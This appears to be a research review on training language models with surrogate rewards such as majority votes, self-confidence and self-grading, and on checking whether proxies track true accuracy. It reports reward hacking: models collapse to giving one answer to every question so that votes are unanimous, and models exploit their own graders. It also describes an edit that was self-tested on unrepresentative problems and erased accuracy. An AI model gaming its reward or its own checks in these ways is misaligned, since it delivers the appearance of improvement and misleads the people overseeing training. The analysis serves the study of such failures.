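The length-dependent errors marked the longest correct outputs as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The same error rate was therefore harmless or disastrous, depending on whether the errors shared a pattern. Confidence rewards have the same weakness, since they favour the same kind of output on every question. Intuitor's cosine was 0.90 on this model and 0.97 after correcting for length, but on the Llama models it was only 0.76 to 0.79 even with the correction.

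This explains how the model can correct some of its majority answers. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes for 20 steps and tested it on the hardest MATH-500 problems. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, although the model had not trained on those problems.

But training on the correct answers worked better. On the full MATH-500, training on voted answers raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from correct answers. Yet the accuracy of a vote of 64 samples rose from 74.7 per cent to only 77.2 per cent with voted answers, compared with 84.5 per cent with correct answers. So most of the benefit of training on voted answers was sharpening, even though each update pointed in nearly the right direction. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors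 of successive steps are slightly correlated, which may contribute to the difference over time.

Their argument is also weaker for self-edits than for a varied set of maths problems. A model that confuses the canal's opening with the start of its construction could make related mistakes on several of the five questions, and these errors would not cancel out.

### Do the labels need to mean anything?

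Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their own training runs, which use only a Qwen model.

The improvement is surprising because a random reward is independent of the output, so its average score-function gradient is zero. The improvement has to come from another part of the training. It may come from the clipping in GRPO and PPO, which limits changes in an output's probability and may affect common and rare outputs differently. Another possible explanation is that the model saw test problems during pretraining, so almost any training that changes how it answers could bring out memorised solutions.

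He et al. found something similar with wrong labels. They selected 32 problems on which the majority answer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base was wrong and trained the model using its majority votes as labels. A few early labels happened to be right, but after 100 steps every label was wrong. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved.

An improvement in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the labels it was trained on contain useful information. Partly for this reason, Zuo and colleagues also tested other families. Llama-3.1-8B gained an average of 8.2 points across the four tests, about a third of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 23.8. Mistral-Nemo gained 9.4 points on AMC and 10.2 on MATH-500 but fell from 0.8 per cent to zero on AIME. So TTRL can improve models from other families, but its most striking results come from Qwen. Training the same models with random labels would show how much of each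 gain comes from the vote.

### What happens when training continues

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes for much longer. They used three training sets and tested the model on other problems. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, and with two of the training sets it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on correct answers.

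On the third set, DAPO, which contains about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed as the voting reward jumped to its maximum. The model had learnt to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. The problem is in the objective, because a model that answers "1" to every question makes each vote unanimous and earns a reward of 1 for every output without solving anything.

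The same thing happened on MATH, one of the two easier sets, when training lasted more than two passes over the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports a sharp decline with majority voting on MATH in three Qwen models.

He et al. tested whether better training settings could prevent the collapse. They compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples. Nearly every setting led to a rise followed by a fall, and even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps.

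The rewards failed in different ways. With voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole output made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. At 0.9 per token, ten tokens have a probability of 0.35 and 100 tokens about 0.00003. Rewards that average confidence over the tokens made answers too long and repetitive, since a phrase becomes easy to predict once the model has written it several times.

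Self-grading kept working for longer on a task where checking is much easier than solving. In Countdown puzzles, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution needs only arithmetic. He and colleagues had models judge their own solutions and trained them with the verdicts as rewards. The rewards became less accurate at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own grading, but then recovered. The accuracy of an instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion weights rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent. The base model improved with only one of the two grading prompts. The researchers class this method with external checks such as running code, but the model is still the grader, and most tasks have no check as simple as arithmetic.

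### Ways to avoid the collapse

One response is to train on very little data. He et al. trained the model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. Training remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, the model's answers to each problem soon all matched, which left little to learn, and the weights stopped changing much. This may be why TTRL works on small tests, but the collapse on larger sets limits how far this kind of training can scale.

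Shafayat and colleagues instead labelled every problem once, by a vote among the original model's answers, and used those labels throughout training. Giving the same answer to every problem no longer earns a full reward, because the labels don't change with the model. Training was more stable than when votes were retaken during training, and accuracy was comparable to the peak reached that way.

Wilson and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about frozen labels. After 20 steps of training, the original model's votes were right on 33 per cent of problems, almost the same as the 35 per cent for fresh votes. But an update based on the frozen labels moved the model only 63 per cent as far in the right direction as one based on correct answers, while an update based on fresh votes moved it 98 per cent as far. The two findings are compatible because Wilson and colleagues measured a single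 update, not a whole run, and a smaller step in a useful direction slows learning but need not lower the final accuracy.

Easier problems also help, because the model's majority answer is more likely to be right at the start. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO on which the model's votes were most decisive, a selection that requires no answer key. The model then kept improving over three passes through the data, and its accuracy became comparable to that of a model trained on all of DAPO with correct answers. This filter works only if decisive votes are usually right, since it would also keep problems on which the vote is decisive because most of the model's answers share a misconception.

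Other methods change how the model votes. *Co-rewarding* compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version, and its voting accuracy stays stable where that of ordinary voting declines. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers, so that a popular mistake doesn't gain votes from round to round. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant each problem's leading answer is and how often that answer changes, and intervenes before the right answer disappears from the samples.

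The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat et al. found that accuracy on different tests peaked at nearly the same step, and that 1 per cent of DAPO was enough to identify it, which still requires correct answers to about 174 problems. He et al. use the timing of the collapse to predict which models will benefit most from training on correct answers. This measure also requires correct answers, although they write that it needs no answer key. They define the collapse as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 per cent, and reward accuracy is calculated from the correct answers.

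## How can one tell whether a surrogate follows the real target?

Shafayat and colleagues could tell when majority voting had stopped helping only because they had correct answers to some of the problems. Checking any surrogate likewise takes at least a few measurements of the true target. The usual check scores some candidates on both the surrogate and the true target, then compares the two sets of scores. A surrogate can do well in that comparison and still be dangerous to train on.

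### A good ranking with a bad winner

Suppose the model starts with one right answer out of five on the canal passage and writes 41 self-edits. Someone runs the inner update for each and compares the gain with a surrogate's prediction:

| Self-edit | Number | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague summary | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One useful fact | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two useful facts | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
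| Three useful facts | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fluent text with wrong dates | 1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The surrogate is exactly right about 40 of the 41 self-edits, but its favourite is the only one that makes the model worse.

For the candidate that the surrogate scores highest, the gap between predicted and measured gain is 0.9, but the common measures barely reflect this error. Over all candidates, the average gap is only 0.02, and the correlation between predicted and measured gains is 0.82. Pairwise ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the surrogate puts in the right order, is 94 per cent, leaving out pairs with equal measured gains. All three measures give every candidate the same weight, whereas an outer loop concentrates on the candidates with the highest scores.

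Comparing advantages within a group is closer to what training uses. In a group with one self-edit of each kind, the predicted advantages are −0.38, −0.18, +0.02, +0.22 and +0.32, while the true ones are −0.2, 0, +0.2, +0.4 and −0.4, giving a cosine of 0.11. Without the bad self-edit, the last one listed, the advantages in a group agree perfectly. At first only about one in eight groups of five contains it, so a check on a few groups could easily miss the problem.

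This measure avoids one problem with the overall correlation. A surrogate's predictions could correlate with the measured gains across passages simply because it predicts larger gains for unfamiliar passages than for familiar ones, even if it couldn't tell a good self-edit from a bad one for the same passage.

The most direct test is to train the outer loop on the surrogate, then measure the true target, which is accuracy after the inner update on new passages. This takes a full training run per surrogate, and a good result doesn't prove that the surrogate caused it. For example, Absolute Zero's solver made most of its improvement without the difficulty reward, and Qwen models can improve even when trained on wrong labels.

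### What one training step does to the true reward

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive a link between the agreement of advantages and the result of training. They train a model on grades from a weak grader, the proxy, when what they want is high grades from a strong one, the expert. Assume that a small training step changes the probability of each output y in proportion to its current probability and its proxy advantage:

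Δp(y) ≈ η · p(y) · A_proxy(y)

where η sets the size of the step. If R(y) is the expert's reward, the change in the average expert reward is

ΔJ ≈ Σ Δp(y) · R(y) = η · E[ A_proxy(y) · R(y) ] = η · E[ A_proxy(y) · A_expert(y) ]

The last equality holds because proxy advantages average to zero, so subtracting the average expert reward from R does not change the result. The true reward therefore changes in proportion to the average product of the two advantages, which is their inner product. A small step on the proxy raises the true reward if this inner product is positive and lowers it if it is negative.

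For the 41 self-edits, the average product is 0.044. A step on the measured gains themselves would give their variance, 0.055, so the surrogate achieves 80 per cent of the possible improvement despite its one bad error. But each step also makes the bad self-edit more common. Applying the same rule over and over gives:

| Share of the bad self-edit | Average predicted gain | Average measured gain | Average product of advantages |
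|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.044 |
| 13% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 42% | 0.64 | 0.26 | −0.020 |

The measured gain peaks when the product reaches zero and then falls below its starting value, while the predicted gain keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, which also happened with LM2LM's fixed predictor. One wrong score in 41 is enough to cause it.

The formula assumes that each output's probability changes independently, but in a neural network, making one text more probable also changes the probability of similar texts. For a system like SEAL, the formula covers only the score term of the gradient.

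### How long a proxy stays useful

Ye and Benton tested the idea on two writing tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Each time, the proxy was the small model itself acting as a grader. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. Training on the unimproved proxy, and stopping when the expert's scores began to fall, achieved 8 per cent of that gain for stories and 39 per cent for plans.

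To measure fidelity, they calculated the correlation between proxy and expert advantages for each prompt and averaged it over prompts. The correlation was positive from the start with the default grading prompts, and changing the grading prompt raised or lowered it by about 0.1. They needed on the order of a thousand expert grades to measure it cleanly. For self-edits, each grade would require an inner update, so measuring the correlation once could take more updates than a whole round of SEAL.

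*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) described how training against a learned reward model first improves the true result and eventually worsens it. In Ye and Benton's later experiments, this over-optimisation set in within a few hundred training steps, though the timing depended on how they had built the proxy. A proxy trained to predict only the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 steps, and did so again after every update with fresh scores. Proxies trained on the expert's full written critiques lasted much longer. With enough critiques, they recovered the whole gain from training on the expert, using a third as many expert grades on the story task and a tenth as many on the research task.

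A proxy's initial correlation with the real target was a poor guide to how long it would keep following that target. Among proxies built in similar ways, a higher correlation usually led to better results. But when Ye and Benton put a few graded examples in the proxy's prompt, they found prompts that had high correlations yet failed sooner than written rubrics.

A further experiment used each of the proxies from successive rounds of updating to train the original model again from scratch. All of the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on text close to the original model's, so a check on that text would have rated them about the same. After several hundred steps of training, the proxies from later rounds agreed with the expert better. Training on the proxies from rounds two and three recovered the full gain, but training on the first, which had learnt only from the original model's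 text, did not.

The first-order formula was also too optimistic, nearly always predicting that the expert's reward would rise, even while the reward was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that losses come more suddenly than gains, because a story can collapse into incoherence or run on far too long. A formula based on small steps can't predict such sudden losses.

For prompted proxies, they used a simpler check, collecting 100 expert grades every 50 steps to see whether the average had dropped. An average takes far fewer measurements to estimate than a correlation, and it captures what one cares about. The check has to be frequent because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse. These results come from one or two runs per method, with language models standing in for human experts, so the step counts are rough.

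### Errors that do nothing and errors that help

Correlation and ranking accuracy treat every disagreement with the true reward as a fault. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that this is wrong, because the effect of an error depends on what the model is likely to write. Their analysis uses logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. In the simplest case, where outputs share no features, the logit of output y grows at the rate

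p(y) · A(y)

where A(y) is its advantage under the proxy. An error on a text that the model almost never writes has little effect, because p(y) is close to zero. An error also does no harm if it moves a poor text from one below-average score to another, since the text becomes less probable either way.

The best-known harmful error is giving a bad output a high score, as with the wrong dates above. Giving it a middling score can also do harm. If the bad output is common and scores above average, training may first make it even more common, which delays the shift to better outputs.

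The same delay explains how an error can help. Suppose the model writes an excellent self-edit 1 per cent of the time, which leads to an accuracy of 1, and a decent one 30 per cent of the time, which leads to 0.8. It also writes 69 useless ones, each 1 per cent of the time, which lead to 0. The average accuracy is 0.25. The excellent self-edit has a larger advantage than the decent one (0.75 against 0.55), but because it is rare, its logit grows at a rate of only 0.0075, while the decent one's grows at 0.165. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the decent self-edit's faster growth reduces the excellent one's share from 1 to 0.96 per cent after a step of size 1.

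If the surrogate wrongly gives the decent self-edit a score of 0, nothing competes with the excellent one any more, and the same step raises the excellent one's share to 1.01 per cent. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough.

The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and a very simple model. Shang and colleagues report similar trends with sampled gradients, but small groups would be a problem for self-edits. If the model writes five self-edits per passage, 95 per cent of the groups won't contain the excellent one. With the "helpful" error, every reward in those groups is 0 and the model learns nothing from them, whereas the true rewards would at least teach it to write the decent self-edit.

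Partial credit raises the same issue in practice. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and a stricter one gave a point only for following both. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the strict reward could teach both. When the instructions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit taught both instructions quickly and the strict reward failed.

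They also used the theory to improve ranking accuracy as a measure. Their harm-aware version does not count a wrongly ordered pair as an error if the surrogate scores the worse output below the model's average. If that average is 0.5 and the surrogate gives the better output 0.1 and the worse one 0.3, the order is wrong, but training will tend to make both less probable.

To test whether accuracy predicts improvement, they trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the accuracy measured before training with the increase in true reward. Another reward model supplied the true reward. The harm-aware version usually predicted the increase better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but its rank correlation with the increase stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variance in the ranks, so neither version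 is a safe way to choose a reward model.

### Does a larger proxy gain mean a larger gain in accuracy?

One can also compare how much the surrogate and the true target change during optimisation. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) does this with a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt contains several worked examples followed by a new question. The method adjusts the examples' embeddings, the vectors that represent their tokens inside the model, until the model becomes more confident about the answers in the examples. The model then answers the new question.

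The proxy has a value between 0 and 1:

f = 0.6·C + 0.3·R + 0.1·G

C is the model's average confidence in the examples' answers. R is the 10th percentile of the answer tokens' probabilities, and G measures how much confidence rises from one example to the next. The proxy does not use the new question, so a higher f does not guarantee a better answer to it.

On 12 tasks, average accuracy rose from 67 to 71 per cent for Llama 3.1-8B, from 65 to 72 for Qwen3-4B and from 45 to 48 for Gemma 2-2B. Saglam and Kalogerias then tested whether tasks with larger gains in the surrogate also had larger gains in accuracy. The rank correlation was statistically significant for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen, which had improved the most. Raising a surrogate can evidently improve average accuracy even when the size of its rise does not reliably predict the size of the improvement. The result for Qwen could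 also be due to the small number of tasks, because with only 12 a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant.

They attribute Qwen's result to two tasks. On Order Check, Qwen already answered every question correctly, so accuracy couldn't rise. On Duplication Check, where the answer is always true or false, the proxy rose a lot but accuracy rose only from 73 to 75 per cent. They think the model became more certain that it should answer "true" or "false" without getting better at choosing between them.

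Without Order Check and Duplication Check, the correlation for Qwen is significant. Leaving out Order Check seems fair, but on Duplication Check the surrogate rose without the target. The test was meant to detect such cases, so leaving this one out makes the surrogate look better. A combined test that keeps both tasks gives p = 0.03 across the three models, which is evidence of a correlation in at least one of them, but not necessarily in all three. On the two tasks that required exact copying, the surrogate improved but accuracy didn't change for any model.

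### Testing an edit before keeping it

When it is practical to test true accuracy, the surrogate doesn't have to be reliable. It can be used to suggest changes, and the test results can determine which ones to keep. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built around Qwen3.5-27B. The model receives its own weights and its graded answers to practice maths problems, and it writes code that changes the weights directly. There is no inner training run, so testing an edit only requires answering questions.

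The model can run itself 20 times per session and can use these runs for paired tests, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For problem i, let dᵢ be the share of right answers with the edit minus the share without it. The estimated gain over m problems is the average of the dᵢ, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √m. Pairing makes the estimate less noisy because a hard problem lowers both versions' scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared effect.

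The main experiment adds a gate, which tests each edit once on reserved practice problems before the model submits it. The model can neither read these problems nor use them during the session. It sees the result and then submits the edit or withdraws it. In the first eight sessions, it withdrew five edits and submitted three. Fan and colleagues evaluated the three submitted edits on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers each. From a base of 57.2 per cent, the edit from session 2 raised accuracy by 4.0 points and the one from session 8 by 6.6 points. Both results have p-values below 0.00001 in a test that Fan and colleagues had fixed in advance.

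The better edit made the same change to a parameter in every linear-attention layer, after which fewer answers hit the token limit. On the practice problems, about 95 per cent of the unedited model's finished answers were already right. The edit may therefore have helped the model finish within the limit more than it improved its mathematics. Accuracy still rose, but this possible explanation is a reason not to expect the same gain on other tasks.

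Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, but this claim is based on three submitted edits. Every session began from the original weights, so the edits didn't build on one another, and three improvements of different sizes will appear in increasing order one time in six by chance.

In an earlier protocol without the reserved problems, the model tested its edit on 39 problems from the practice set it had used to find the edit, and accuracy rose by 7.3 points. On the 490 held-out problems, the gain was 1.1 points. The two tests also had different token limits (4,096 and 16,384), so selection may not account for the whole difference.

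The choice of test problems matters as much as their number. The nine-billion-weight version of the model tested its edits only on a few problems that it already got wrong, which can't reveal a loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that cut its held-out accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. In one session, the larger model made an edit that helped on ten problems it had picked because its answers to them went in circles. The edit made almost no difference on a broader set of 30, so the model withdrew it.

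### What repeated testing does to the estimate

A gate also lets some useless edits through. Imagine a test with 1,000 problems, one answer each, and edits that do nothing except turn 5 per cent of the answers from wrong to right and another 5 per cent from right to wrong at random. The measured gain then has a standard error of √(0.1/1000), or one percentage point. The more such edits one tests, the better the best of them looks:

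| Useless edits tested | Chance that at least one passes at the 5% level | Average measured gain of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 points |
| 8 | 34% | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 99% | 2.5 points |

The same selection error affects SEAL's rule of keeping the best of five self-edits. The error can't explain Fan and colleagues' two large gains, because their p-values remain below 0.0001 even when multiplied by eight, the number of sessions.

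The error grows much faster if the results of one test influence the next edit. Suppose a model tries 20 useless changes on the same 1,000 problems and combines the ten or so that appear to help. By chance, those changes show an average gain of 0.8 points each. If the effects add up, the combined edit appears to gain eight points on those problems but gains nothing on new ones. Reserved problems prevent this only while they stay out of the search. If later sessions could learn which edits had passed, or if an outer loop trained on the verdicts, the reserved set would gradually become part of the training data, and only fresh problems would give an unbiased estimate.

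Testing on fresh problems requires many of them. In Fan and colleagues' evaluation of the earlier edit, each version of the model gave 3,920 answers, and the p-value of 0.038 implies a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a gain of one point is barely detectable even with that many answers. SEAL uses only about 15 answers per self-edit.
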